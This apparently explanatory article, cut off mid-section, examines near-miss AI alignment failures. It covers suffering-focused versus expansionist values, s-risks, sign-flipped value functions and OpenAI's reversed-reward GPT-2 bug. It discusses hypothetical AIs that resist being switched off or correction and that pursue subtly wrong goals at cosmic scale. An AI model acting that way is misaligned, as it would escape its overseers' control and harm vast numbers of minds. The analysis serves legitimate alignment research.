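# Near-miss AI alignment failures as common ground between suffering-focused and expansionist values

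## Two families of values and the outcomes they rank

AI alignment is the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. The failure people in the field discuss most is an AI that has goals unrelated to human values and kills everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In a near miss, the AI's goals are almost what its makers intended, but an error makes the result very bad, and in the worst cases worse than human extinction.

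Much of the writing about near misses comes from people whose main moral concern is preventing suffering. People who hope for a vast, flourishing civilisation also have reason to fear these failures, though the two groups disagree on many other questions, such as how great a loss human extinction would be. How much they can agree about near misses depends on how each group ranks possible futures and how much better it considers some than others.

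### Suffering-focused and expansionist values

Suffering-focused values prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on a very large scale, uses the wider term "downside-focused". *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (Gloor, 2018) applies the term to any view that in practice mainly recommends making bad things less likely, whether the bad thing is suffering, inequality or frustrated preferences.

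The strictest suffering-focused views give suffering lexical priority, meaning that no amount of happiness can make up for an increase in suffering, at least when the suffering is intense. Some versions of negative utilitarianism take this form. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also describes milder views, under which suffering can be outweighed, but only by a great deal of good.

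Other people reach similar priorities without claiming that pain weighs more than pleasure. Many accept the Asymmetry, the principle that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Examples include Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism, which holds that a satisfied preference is no better than no preference at all, and David Benatar's case against having children. Prioritarians, who usually cite Derek Parfit, hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. An old idea with roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism holds that happiness is just the absence of suffering, so pleasure is worth having only because it displaces discomfort.

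Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, report an objection to these views from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who finds it remarkably difficult to state any acceptable theory on which adding a happy person is neutral. Fehige and Benatar escape the objection, but their views imply that a new life is neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustration at all, which most people find very hard to accept.

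Expansionist values, which Gloor calls "upside-focused", put great weight on a very large, flourishing future civilisation. The standard example is classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness, subtracts suffering and treats the two as symmetrical. Some pluralists, who also value things like achievement and life projects, are expansionists too. Much of the case for these values rests on how large the future could be. Sotala and Gloor collect published estimates that a single star could support up to 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that leaving these resources unused would be an enormous waste. A few expansionists go further and put overriding weight on conscious life continuing, more or less regardless of how it feels to live it.

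Which family a view belongs to depends partly on matters of fact. In Gloor's scheme, someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally counts as an expansionist only if good futures are easier to bring about than bad ones are to prevent. Gloor estimates that a near-maximally happy future is about 40 times less likely than the whole range of futures in which space colonisation leads to much less happiness. A sufficiently pessimistic utilitarian could therefore have the same practical priorities as someone with suffering-focused values, even though they disagree about ethics. Rights-based theories don't fit neatly into either family, but they also condemn mass suffering when it violates someone's right to decent treatment or leaves them no way out.

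### Four scenarios and the gaps between them

To show where the families differ, Gloor describes four simplified futures, all of which last equally long.

| Scenario | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Business as usual | Earth remains the only known place with suffering, and life goes on as now, with extreme poverty, mental illness, factory farms and wild animals that mostly die young |
| Astronomical suffering | Space colonisation produces an astronomical population with little or no happiness; 90% suffer at medium intensity, 10% at strong or unbearable intensity |
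| Small paradise | Suffering is gone and everyone is happier than present technology allows, but only on Earth |
| Astronomical paradise | The same happiness across as many galaxies as possible, with their resources turned into flourishing lives |

Nearly everyone ranks these outcomes in the same order, from astronomical suffering as the worst to astronomical paradise as the best. (A strict suffering reducer would rank the two paradises equally, or in practice prefer the small one, since expanding into space carries risks.) The two families of values disagree about how much better one outcome is than another. Expansionists see by far the largest gap between small and astronomical paradise, and may not consider small paradise much of an achievement. For suffering-focused people, the largest gap is between astronomical suffering and everything else.

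The distances between outcomes matter more than their order. A value function, V, gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. An action that moves a probability p from outcome A to outcome B changes expected value by p × (V(B) − V(A)). Gloor supposes a 10% chance of business as usual and a 10% chance of astronomical suffering. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise without suffering, a gain of 0.10 × (V(paradise) − V(business as usual)). A second project would shift one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual, a gain of 0.01 × (V(business as usual) − V(astronomical suffering)). The second project is better whenever the gap below business as usual is more than ten times the gap above it. This condition is easily met if V counts only suffering, because the gap above is the misery of one planet and the gap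 below is the misery of a colonised universe. If V also counts happiness and the paradise is astronomical in scale, the gap above is enormous too, and the first project can be better.

In Gloor's scenarios, someone or something has optimised astronomical paradise for flourishing. In astronomical suffering, most inhabitants suffer only moderately, and nothing in the description requires anyone to have aimed at their suffering, so the two futures are not equally extreme. Sotala and Gloor point out that classical utilitarians may count 10^20 miserable lives as exactly as bad as 10^20 happy lives are good. For them, a future as thoroughly optimised for misery as the paradise is for happiness would therefore be about as bad as the paradise is good. Gloor's four scenarios do not include such a future, which is partly why expansionists have less to lose than to gain in them.

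### Futures that rank below extinction

None of the four scenarios is extinction, the outcome writers on AI risk usually have in mind. Their stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that takes the universe apart to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip outcome stands for any future shaped by goals unrelated to human values, in which everyone dies and the resources go to something worthless. It is a convenient zero point, but a slightly idealised one, because Gloor thinks an AI with no concern for suffering might well create suffering minds as tools, or inside simulations, while pursuing its goal.

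Sotala and Gloor argue, by analogy with individuals, that a civilisation can survive in conditions worse than its own end. In a survey of hospital patients with severe illness, a majority rated each of several conditions as worse than death, including incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed. Most of those answers were predictions about a condition the patient was not in, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. The decisions of people who choose voluntary euthanasia are better evidence.

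Suppose a classical utilitarian counts a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and a life that never happens as 0. Any future with more unhappy lives than happy ones then has a negative total, which makes it worse than a future with no lives at all. If happy lives would eventually outnumber the unhappy ones, a classical utilitarian could accept a terrible period along the way. But if the balance stays negative over everyone who will ever live, which Sotala and Gloor call a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", classical utilitarianism rules it out under all circumstances.

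So people can believe that some futures are worse than extinction without holding suffering-focused values. Gloor says, from impression rather than polling, that many people with upside-focused views would agree that such futures exist. He thinks the real dispute is over how readily to call a future worth having, given the suffering in it and the risks along the way. For utilitarians, the existence of futures worse than extinction follows from their theory. It does not follow for the minority who value the survival of consciousness above everything else, and they may be the only expansionists with no stake in avoiding them.

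### S-risk and hyperexistential risk

Two terms for very bad futures are easily confused. The first, s-risk, is short for suffering risk and means a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, which Sotala and Gloor take to be vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. David Althaus and Gloor had earlier written of "cosmically significant amounts", and Gloor's 2018 essay uses a relative threshold, under which the suffering must be significant compared with the future suffering that people can expect to influence. Under each definition, whether a future qualifies depends on how much suffering it contains, regardless of what else is in it.

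The term "hyperexistential risk" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment as a field. His *Separation from hyperexistential risk* defines it as an artificial general intelligence (a system with broad, human-like competence) whose outcome is worse than "quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips". This definition compares a whole future with the paperclip outcome.

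In a future of 10^25 people where 99% are very well off and 1% live in constant misery, 10^23 people would be miserable, nearly a trillion times as many as have ever been born. This is an s-risk, and Gloor uses the same proportions to show that an s-risk can be part of a future most people would call wonderful. Whether it is also a hyperexistential risk depends on the value function used to rank it. On the simple +1 and −1 count, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 per person, close to the best possible, and it ranks above the paperclip outcome unless one miserable life outweighs 99 happy ones. A classical utilitarian would gladly accept it while regretting the misery. Someone who holds that no happiness can compensate for torment would rank it below a lifeless universe of paperclips. Between these views, according to Gloor, a weakly downside-focused person ranks it roughly level with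 business as usual.

An outcome can also be worse than quick extinction without necessarily involving suffering on an astronomical scale. For example, an AI could keep today's humans alive in torment for a few decades before killing them, and never create anyone else.

The term "s-risk" is not always used the same way. The talk *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks* puts s-risks at the extreme of both severity and scope, with outcomes "even worse than non-existence" that could affect beings across the whole universe for the entire far future. If "worse than non-existence" describes the outcome as a whole, s-risk in this sense is close to hyperexistential risk, and an expansionist would no longer count the 99% happy future as an s-risk. The broader definition is more common, and it is the one under which the two families disagree. Both would want to remove the misery of the 1%, but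 only the strictest suffering reducers, going by their own values alone, would consider it an improvement to remove the happy 99% too.

The two families therefore agree most easily about the worst futures, those that nearly every value function ranks below one filled with paperclips. Near misses matter to both families because some might lead to such futures.

### Where the idea of a near miss came from

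In industrial safety, a near miss is an accident that almost happened and hurt nobody. Brian Tomasik notes in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, that the term means nearly the opposite in AI alignment, where an AI's makers narrowly miss their target and the narrow miss causes a great deal of harm.

The idea predates its name. By May 2012, a draft on the forum LessWrong, *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, already argued that a nearly friendly AI can be more dangerous than one whose builders never tried to make it friendly. ("Friendly AI", or FAI, was then the usual term for an aligned AI.) Its examples are grotesque, but none involves suffering on a cosmic scale. In one, an AI that loves humanity euthanizes it, as an owner might a sick old dog. In another, an AI cuts people's brains in two to satisfy the slightly different wishes of each half.

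That element came from the suffering reducers. Tomasik's essay refers readers to an explanation of near misses that Althaus wrote in 2014. In May of that year, the Center on Long-Term Risk published Tomasik (2014), *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. Its current version has a passage on humans getting an AI's values "almost right but not exactly right", but it also includes quotations from 2015 and 2016, so the passage may have been added after publication.

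In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) made near misses a separate category between two others. One is AI that does exactly what its makers want when they want something bad, such as the punishment of sinners. The other is uncontrolled AI, whose goals nobody intended. Near misses are cases where careful people tried to get things right but made a mistake. Two years later, Gloor was willing to apply the term loosely to AI that faithfully serves unethical or incompetent creators. The 2016 division is more useful for thinking about safeguards, because when an AI faithfully carries out a cruel instruction, there is no engineering error to catch.

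Yudkowsky treated the problem as one of design. His page, which he last edited in December 2017, does not use the words "near miss" and concerns human values in general, with no special priority for suffering. He worried that an AI built to represent everything people care about is only a small change away from one that pursues the reverse, and he proposed that designers keep their systems far from any design that would do so. Gloor argued in his 2018 essay that early AI designs should not yet try to specify human values in full, and he cited Yudkowsky's page as making the same point.

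Tomasik's essay on near misses, from 2018 or later, connects the two lines of work. Its first case is Yudkowsky's example of a reversed goal. Tomasik adds a second, in which an AI tries to create happy minds but creates mentally ill ones. He defines a near-miss catastrophe broadly enough to cover people as well. It happens when one agent tries to convey a goal to another, the goal changes slightly on the way, and the outcome is worse than if the first agent had never tried. One of his examples is the Buddhist custom of freeing captive animals, which has led hunters to trap birds for believers to buy and release, and sometimes to trap the same birds again. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes, but he is less sure that this would hold for an AI that cared about suffering in almost the right way.

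## Why an almost-aligned AI could be worse than an alien one

In *The Problem*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, write that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with anything like current methods, they expect human extinction. If the danger comes from alien goals, meaning goals unrelated to human values, then moving an AI's goals closer to those values ought to help, even when the attempt falls short. The case against this assumption has four premises:

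1. An AI whose goals have nothing to do with human values has no reason to create sentient minds for their own sake.
2. An AI whose goals are close to human values does have a reason to create them, possibly in enormous numbers.
3. Some errors leave minds in the AI's goals but make the lives of those minds bad.
4. A powerful AI would repeat the same error everywhere it could reach.

If all four claims are true, some near misses would contain far more suffering than a future shaped by alien goals. Tomasik and Gloor both make similar arguments, and they raise several of the objections themselves.

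### What an alien AI needs minds for

A paperclip maximiser has no use for minds in its final product, but turning galaxies into paperclips might involve a great many minds. In 2016, Gloor listed worker robots, factories, supercomputers and machinery for colonising space among the things such an AI might build. Some of these could contain suffering subroutines, parts of a larger system that can themselves feel pain.

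Sotala and Gloor argue for this possibility from evolution. Since evolution produced pain, which guides behaviour, pain may be the simplest way to do so. They also cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific actions such as fleeing or attacking, while positive ones encourage open-ended behaviour such as play, which builds skills, health and friendships. An AI running a command economy would have much more use for workers that avoid damage than for workers that make friends, so it might build a workforce that feels distress and hardly any joy.

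An alien AI might also simulate minds for research. It could experiment on simulated humans to learn psychology, or simulate the history of life on Earth to estimate how common other civilisations are. A detailed enough simulation would repeat the suffering of wild animals. If the AI met another civilisation, the two might fight.

How much of this would happen depends on the alien AI's goal. An AI that always gains from one more paperclip loses paperclips whenever it uses resources on a simulation, so it has a reason to run few of them. Gloor contrasts it with a "paperclip protector", which only has to keep a single paperclip safe and can use the rest of the universe's resources to guard it. An AI that cares only about its own reward signal would be in a similar position. The paperclip maximiser may therefore be one of the milder alien AIs, and comparing near misses only with it makes them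 look worse than they should.

A second complication is that Gloor expects alien goals to have no direct connection to sentient beings unless the AI's design imitates the human brain. A brain-like AI could end up with goals about minds even if nobody had tried to give it such goals.

The concern about suffering in software also assumes that software can suffer, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls philosophically controversial. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor replies that even a 5% credence that it can would matter a great deal, because so many minds could be involved. If software cannot suffer, though, the alien future looks much better, while a near-miss AI could still create biological creatures and mistakenly make them suffer.

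The first premise is therefore true of an alien AI's aims, but a future shaped by such an AI could still contain suffering.

### Minds as the purpose

An AI with roughly human values would create minds on purpose. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives the example of an AI that people ask to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. Gloor adds that people also value activities involving agency, which tends to come with sentience, so an AI with these values might create many minds even without being told to.

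A simple product shows why this matters. Let R be the resources an AI controls, f the fraction that goes into sentient minds, n the number of minds per unit of resources and i the average suffering per mind. Total suffering is then

S = R × f × n × i

Suppose an alien AI uses 1% of its resources for computations that happen to be sentient, and a near-miss AI uses all of its resources for sentient minds. If both have the same resources and create the same number of minds per unit of resources, the near-miss AI creates 100 times as many minds. Its future then contains more suffering if its minds suffer, on average, more than a hundredth as much as the alien AI's.

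The instruction that goes wrong, to fill the universe with happy minds, would come mainly from expansionists. A negative utilitarian would have no wish to do this, and Tomasik concludes that an AI built on negative utilitarian values would best avoid this particular failure. The risk is greatest from an AI that pursues human values as a whole on a cosmic scale, and much smaller from one with a limited task on Earth.

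Wider moral concern can make a near-miss failure worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate about 28 cows with the computation needed for one human. Many animal advocates value a cow at more than 1/28 of a human. By their values, a future full of badly made cows would contain more suffering than one full of badly made humans. Tomasik calls the calculation crude because the computation needed may depend more on synapses or total brain mass than on neurons. The same reasoning applies to digital minds. If an AI's makers counted only biological creatures, the victims would be limited to those that could physically fit in the reachable universe, but digital minds might take far fewer resources to produce.

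Tomasik also describes an error with the opposite effect, in which a near-miss AI might misunderstand sentience so badly that most of what it built felt nothing. It would then create much less sentience than a properly aligned AI, and perhaps less suffering too. An expansionist would see a universe full of these unfeeling things as a terrible waste, but no worse than one full of paperclips.

### Errors that spoil the minds' lives

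The argument applies only to errors of intermediate size, because a larger error would give the AI goals that don't concern minds at all, and a smaller one would leave the minds fine.

In Tomasik's main example, MisconfiguredMinds, an AI tries to make happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds slightly abnormal brains. It makes as many of these creatures as it can, and they live with severe depression, anxiety, schizophrenia or other mental illness.

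In Gloor's "miserable creatures" scenario, the AI's goals can describe human-like beings and the conditions that are supposed to be good for them, but a programming mistake, loophole or side effect makes those conditions bad. In a milder version from Gloor's later essay, the conditions do not reliably produce happiness, so some of the minds suffer, or all of them suffer some of the time.

The difference between the harsh and mild versions matters to expansionists. If each happy mind counts as +1 and each unhappy one as −1, a future in which 70% of the minds are happy is worth +0.4 per mind and ranks above paperclips, while one in which 30% are happy is worth −0.4 and ranks below them. A strict suffering reducer would consider both futures catastrophes. How many expansionists share the concern therefore depends on how badly the error damages the minds' lives.

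An AI that learns its values from people could also learn the wrong part of them. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper sexual dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. Sotala and Gloor use the case to show how a flawed learning process might give an old prohibition more weight than the suffering it causes. Such a process might also pick up the human tendency to enjoy or celebrate cruelty. This would be a near miss if the AI's makers had meant it to learn the values people would hold after careful thought.

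#### Definitions of suffering fixed too early

There is no settled account of which things can suffer. If an AI's makers write their current best definition into its goals, and the AI prevents changes to those goals, any mind outside that definition has no protection. Gloor gives the example of insect-like digital minds, though he leaves open whether excluding them would be a mistake.

An alien AI would also ignore simulated minds that may be sentient, but Gloor thinks an AI with human values is more likely to create them, because people enjoy things that may involve sentience. It might simulate wildlife for its beauty, or fill virtual-reality games with lifelike characters. Sotala and Gloor point out that a player of today's computer games normally kills thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If those opponents could suffer, a popular game might have far more victims than players.

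This counts as a near miss if the makers meant to protect everything that can suffer but wrote too narrow a definition. It doesn't if they knew about the excluded minds and did not care, because then the AI is doing what they wanted.

#### How easily such errors happen

According to the Anna Karenina principle, many undertakings fail if any one of several things goes wrong. Sotala and Gloor apply this to civilisations under competitive pressure, but it may also be true of minds. A person with good health, good company and interesting work can still be miserable because of one chemical imbalance.

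On the other hand, people are often happier than their circumstances suggest. A study of slum dwellers in Calcutta found them less satisfied with life than richer people, but more satisfied than an outsider might expect. Sotala and Gloor caution that being satisfied with your life is not the same as being free of negative feelings. The study also concerns brains that evolved to cope with hardship, whereas in MisconfiguredMinds the brain is faulty. It is better evidence against Gloor's scenario of miserable creatures, if those creatures have ordinary human minds.

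Other writers expect closeness to human values to help. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on different ways AI could go badly, imagines an AI that starts from a model trained on human culture, has humanlike basic rewards, kills everyone and spreads through space. The essay supposes, for the sake of argument, that this future could be worth about 70% as much as one settled by humans. That figure depends on the assumption that a humanlike AI would have, or create, lives worth living. An expansionist who accepts it would much prefer this AI to a paperclip maximiser, and would want to know how often closeness to human values produces good minds as well as how badly it can fail.

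### Faithful service to cruel or careless values

An AI can also cause enormous suffering when its goals are exactly what its makers intended. Gloor's 2016 paper describes makers who give every living person, including sadists, a planet or galaxy to rule, with no limits on how they treat its inhabitants.

An almost-aligned AI could cause great suffering through carelessness alone. Sotala and Gloor discuss a superintelligence that follows classical utilitarianism and accepts Nick Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives. It might build its colonising robots out of suffering subroutines because a design with less suffering would take longer. Gloor suggests that an AI that cooperated with suffering reducers could avoid most of this pain by giving up relatively little, for example no more than 15% of the happy simulations it would otherwise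 run.

These cases fall outside near misses in Gloor's 2016 division, but much recent writing about AI and suffering concerns exactly this kind of failure.

*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, posted in July 2026 by the forum users jonleighton and david-veldran, announced a paper that treats "uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values" as a separate category from human misuse and misaligned AI. Their scenarios include AI that expands factory farming, AI that improves other measures while neglecting suffering, and AI that replicates lives containing severe, chronic suffering. They consider the underlying problem one of values, not primarily a technical one. Some of their scenarios could still be near misses. If an AI copied lives full of chronic pain, its makers might have thought the pain acceptable, or they might have made the engineering error of forgetting to mention it.

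Others besides suffering reducers share this worry. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, expects the future to lose more value to moral errors than to extinction. Nearly every past society committed atrocities, often without recognising them, and advanced AI could make today's values permanent. He worries more about wild animals than farmed ones, because most people would end factory farming if it were easy but would like to keep nature as it is. He also fears digital versions of factory farms.

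His list of possible errors includes failing to create vast numbers of happy beings, which a strict suffering reducer would not count as a loss. Forethought's *Better Futures* raises a similar concern about lost potential, using the example of a world that has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century but would, if it survived, achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible futures. A future could fall that far short without containing any suffering.

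Other critics think the danger comes from people who want such a future. In September 2026, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* argued that many people involved in AI development lean towards utilitarianism and might risk human extinction for a universe of blissful AIs. On this view, nobody should gamble humanity's survival on the future that Bentham's Bulldog would regret missing.

People who agree that AI could inherit flawed values may disagree about which values are flawed, but an engineering error is easier to agree on. If an AI's makers ask for happy minds and it produces depressed ones, a suffering reducer, a utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism can all see that something has gone wrong, whatever they think of the original request.

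### Repetition, and whether the AI aims at suffering

No two people have exactly the same values, so in a sense everyone's values are a near miss of everyone else's, yet people mostly manage to live together. The last premise, which concerns power, is needed to explain why a slightly wrong AI could be so much worse.

Tomasik models a near-miss AI's values as human values plus random noise, and asks why this noise should be more worrying than the drift of values from one human generation to the next. He answers that human brains are biologically alike, and that basic instincts probably rule out the worst kinds of drift. It is hard to imagine most people wanting to create as much suffering as physically possible. An AI may lack these instincts. Tomasik expects it to work out eventually what its makers meant, but knowing this would not give it a reason to act on it.

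He does not think human values are safe either, and points out that many believers have regarded eternal torture as divine justice. But people with terrible values have usually faced opponents and have eventually died. A superintelligence that controlled the reachable universe might have no effective opponents and never die. If its makers could no longer correct it, it would repeat a single mistake about happiness in every mind it built.

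How bad this would be depends heavily on whether the AI causes suffering deliberately or by accident. In MisconfiguredMinds the suffering is incidental, and the AI gains nothing from making the minds more depressed. It increases the number of minds, f × n, as far as it can, while the suffering per mind, i, stays at the level the error set. An AI that set out to minimise human values would also search for ways to increase i. For this reason, Tomasik expects incidental suffering to be vastly less dense than deliberate suffering.

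Sotala and Gloor illustrate how large the gap could be with Carl Shulman's idea that an advanced civilisation might arrange matter to produce the most pleasure, or the most suffering, per unit of energy. Even if only a modest fraction of resources went into this, the resulting pleasure or suffering could be large enough to dominate a utilitarian's assessment of the whole future.

An alien AI has no reason to increase its workers' pain beyond the point where it helps them work. A robot that feels pain when it damages itself may work better, but a robot in constant agony probably would not. The AI would have no objection to extreme pain, however, if that turned out to be efficient.

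### Would failed alignment leave any minds at all?

Some people in the field think near-miss failures are very unlikely. They expect failed attempts at alignment to usually produce one of two kinds of AI. One pursues a crude stand-in for what people want, such as the signal it receives when someone presses a reward button. The other comes out of training with goals unrelated to the intended ones. People are complicated to specify, and neither kind of AI has a reason to preserve them. On this view, a failed attempt will almost always end in the same empty universe as no attempt.

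Their opponents think some nearly aligned AIs would understand enough of human values to keep people alive but miss something essential, such as freedom or variety. Bentham's Bulldog likewise thinks partial alignment could leave humanity alive but largely powerless.

Part of this dispute can be put in terms of probabilities. Let a be the chance that alignment fully succeeds, and s the chance that people survive if it does not. If people always survive under an aligned AI, then the chance that a future with survivors is a misaligned one is

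(1 − a) × s / (a + (1 − a) × s)

If the chance of full alignment (a) is 30% and the chance that people survive failed alignment (s) is 5%, there is about a 10% chance that any survivors would be living under a misaligned AI. If a is 2% and s is still 5%, that chance is about 71%. Two people can therefore agree that failed alignment usually kills everyone and still disagree about what survival would be like, because one is more optimistic about full success.

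The argument requires only that the AI's goals still refer to minds of some kind, not that humans survive. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds could kill everyone alive today and use their atoms to build its defective creatures. The reward-button AI doesn't meet even this weaker condition, and if most failures are like it, near misses of the kind Tomasik describes are rare.

### A worse tail, and an uncertain average

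Gloor thinks most mistakes in specifying human values would lead to about as much suffering as alien goals typically would. But he suggests that a few could be exceptionally bad, and that the worst near misses may contain more suffering than the average s-risk scenario.

A typical near miss could even be better than an alien future. Tomasik suggests that the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agony, such as being tortured or eaten alive. An alien AI running a simulation of evolution would have no such safeguard. People who think that no amount of milder suffering can be as bad as torture could therefore consider the alien future worse, even if it had far fewer victims.

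To see how the tail and the average come apart, suppose that an alien future contains 1 unit of suffering on average. Suppose also that 99% of near misses contain half a unit, and that the remaining 1% contain k units. The average near miss then contains

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × k = 0.495 + 0.01k

This average exceeds 1 only if k is greater than 50.5. If the worst 1% are 20 times as bad as an alien future, near misses average 0.695 units, which is better than an alien future despite their much worse tail. If the worst 1% are 200 times as bad, the average is 2.495 and near misses are worse. If ordinary near misses contain a full unit, as Gloor's rough equivalence suggests, near misses are worse on average whenever their worst 1% are worse than an alien future.

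Nobody has good estimates for any of these numbers. Tomasik thinks a reversed or nearly reversed goal could be devastating enough to decide the comparison even if it is very unlikely, but he says he has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall. The four premises support the claim about the worst outcomes, provided that at least some failures keep minds in the AI's goals, but they don't settle whether near misses are worse on average.

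Safeguards against the worst cases do not have to wait for an answer. If the worst 1% of near misses contain 200 units each, as in the example, a safeguard that turned them into ordinary near misses would reduce the average from 2.495 units to 0.5. If they contain 20 units each, it would still reduce the average from 0.695 to 0.5.

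## AI that minimises what it was meant to maximise

The most extreme near miss is the reversed goal that worries Tomasik, which is right in every detail except its direction. It comes from an ordinary mistake, a minus sign where there should be a plus. A sign error in most software produces obviously wrong output, but in an AI that searches for the outcome with the highest score, it can produce the opposite of what the makers wanted.

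### How a sign flip works

An AI that maximises V compares the outcomes it can reach and brings about the one with the highest V. After a sign flip it maximises −V instead. Suppose it can choose between a flourishing future with a V of 100, a universe of paperclips with a V of 0 and a universe of torment with a V of −100. The flipped scores are −100, 0 and 100, so it brings about the torment. In general,

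max(−V) = −min(V)

and the outcome that maximises −V is always the one that minimises V. The AI does not need to hate anyone. It carries out the same search as before, on a scale that runs the other way.

A more accurate V can make a flipped AI more dangerous. Suppose V counts only happy people. Neither the paperclips nor the torment contains any, so V is 0 for both, and a flipped AI has no reason to prefer torment. If the makers improve V so that suffering lowers it, the AI they intended to build becomes safer, but a flipped version now has a reason to choose torment over paperclips. Moving the zero point doesn't help, because adding 1,000 to every value of V would make them all positive but the same outcome would still have the lowest value.

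A sign flip also removes most of the difference between the two value families' AIs. If classical utilitarians built the AI, V is happiness minus suffering, and the flipped AI seeks as much suffering and as little happiness as possible. If negative utilitarians built it, V is minus the total suffering, and the flipped AI just maximises suffering. Either way, it would try to fill the reachable universe with suffering, even though a negative utilitarian AI would normally have no reason to create minds.

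### What else has to be right

A flipped AI reaches the worst outcome only if almost everything else about it works.

First, V has to be accurate, particularly about terrible outcomes. The AI's makers will probably have thought much more about good futures than terrible ones. A flipped AI searches the low end of V's scale, where V may be based on few examples, so it could settle on a meaningless arrangement of matter that happens to score very low.

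The AI also has to be competent, and it may not be if it learns its skills from the same reward that has flipped. In a 2020 debate on LessWrong, one commenter imagined a successor to the language model GPT-2 that writes computer programs. If its reward were reversed, it would learn to write broken code, which would make it mostly harmless.

Finally, nobody must catch the error until the AI is too powerful to stop. The chance of a catastrophe is then roughly a product:

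P(V accurate) × P(AI competent) × P(sign flips) × P(nobody catches it)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With made-up values of 10%, 50%, 1% and 1%, the result is 5 in a million. If better alignment research raised the first value to 80% and changed nothing else, the result would rise to 40 in a million, while the chance that V is inaccurate would fall from 90% to 20%. Success at specifying human values therefore increases this particular risk, though in the example the increase is tiny beside the improvement.

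### Flipping something other than V

V is only one of many quantities in an AI that have a sign. The LessWrong user Dach illustrated the difference between V and the others with the way a forum ranks comments (*All of Dach's Comments + Replies*). Suppose a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the forum shows the highest score first.

| Comment | Upvotes | Downvotes | Normal score | Whole score reversed | Only upvotes reversed |
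|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 20 | 2 | 18 | −18 | −22 |
| Unnoticed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abusive | 1 | 15 | −14 | 14 | −16 |

Reversing the whole score puts the abusive comment at the top, which corresponds to a hyperexistential catastrophe. Reversing only the effect of upvotes puts the comment nobody voted on at the top. This ranking is useless but not the opposite of the intended one, and Dach compares it to the paperclip outcome.

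Sign errors can flip a value function V = H − S, where H is happiness and S is suffering, in three ways. Reversing both terms gives S − H, so the AI fills the universe with misery. Reversing only H gives −H − S, which is highest when there are no minds at all, something like the paperclip outcome. Reversing only S gives H + S, so the AI creates as much intense feeling as it can, whether good or bad. This third error could be far worse than the second if misery takes fewer resources to produce than happiness.

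Dach also considered sign errors outside the value function. Developers often give a learning system a bonus for trying new strategies, because a system that never experiments gets stuck. If they reversed the bonus in an AI that was not yet intelligent enough to see why experimenting is useful, it would avoid everything new, including any strategy for repairing itself or preventing people from switching it off. In Dach's second example, a reversed safeguard makes the AI stop updating its model of human wishes while the model is still half-finished. The AI then maximises whatever nonsense the model contains, and the outcome again resembles that of a paperclip maximiser.

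Dach called the forum analogy almost entirely inapplicable, and accepted that the argument doesn't apply to the sign flips that do lead to catastrophe. The argument does show that counting the places where a sign could flip exaggerates the danger, because most of those flips lead to a broken AI or a paperclip-like outcome.

### The reversed reward at OpenAI

Researchers at the AI company OpenAI accidentally reversed a reward, and the result was worse than nonsense. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how they taught GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. GPT-2 was an early language model, a program that writes text by predicting likely next words.

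The researchers first paid raters to read a passage with four short continuations and choose the most positive and happy one. A separate model, the reward model, learned from these choices to give any continuation a score, r. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to write continuations with a high r. When the method worked, 5,000 of these choices were enough for raters to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

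Training on the score alone ruins the writing. In a test that used an automatic measure of cheerfulness, a model with no other constraint wrote strings like "easily easily easily!" So the researchers subtracted a penalty for straying from natural language, and trained the model on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the passage and y is the continuation. The original model writes y with probability ρ(y|x), and the model in training does so with probability π(y|x). The logarithm is 0 if the two probabilities are equal, and about 4.6 if the model in training is 100 times as likely as the original to write y. The average of this logarithm over what the model in training writes is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is never negative. β sets the size of the penalty for this distance.

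#### Working through the signs

The bug came from a refactor, a reorganisation of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged. It flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The two flips did not amount to a complete reversal, which would have produced gibberish.

Write P for the penalty, so that the intended objective is r − P. Reversing all of it gives

−(r − P) = −r + P

A model trained on this gains from text that raters dislike, and gains again from moving away from natural language. As Ziegler and colleagues note, flipping the reward would usually make the text incoherent. But the bug had also reversed the penalty within the objective, which turned r − P into r + P. Reversing the whole then gives

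−(r + P) = −r − P

The penalty changed sign twice and ended up as it started, while the reward changed sign once. Ziegler and colleagues do not print the faulty code, but this arrangement fits their description and the fluent text that came out. Some invented scores show the effect:

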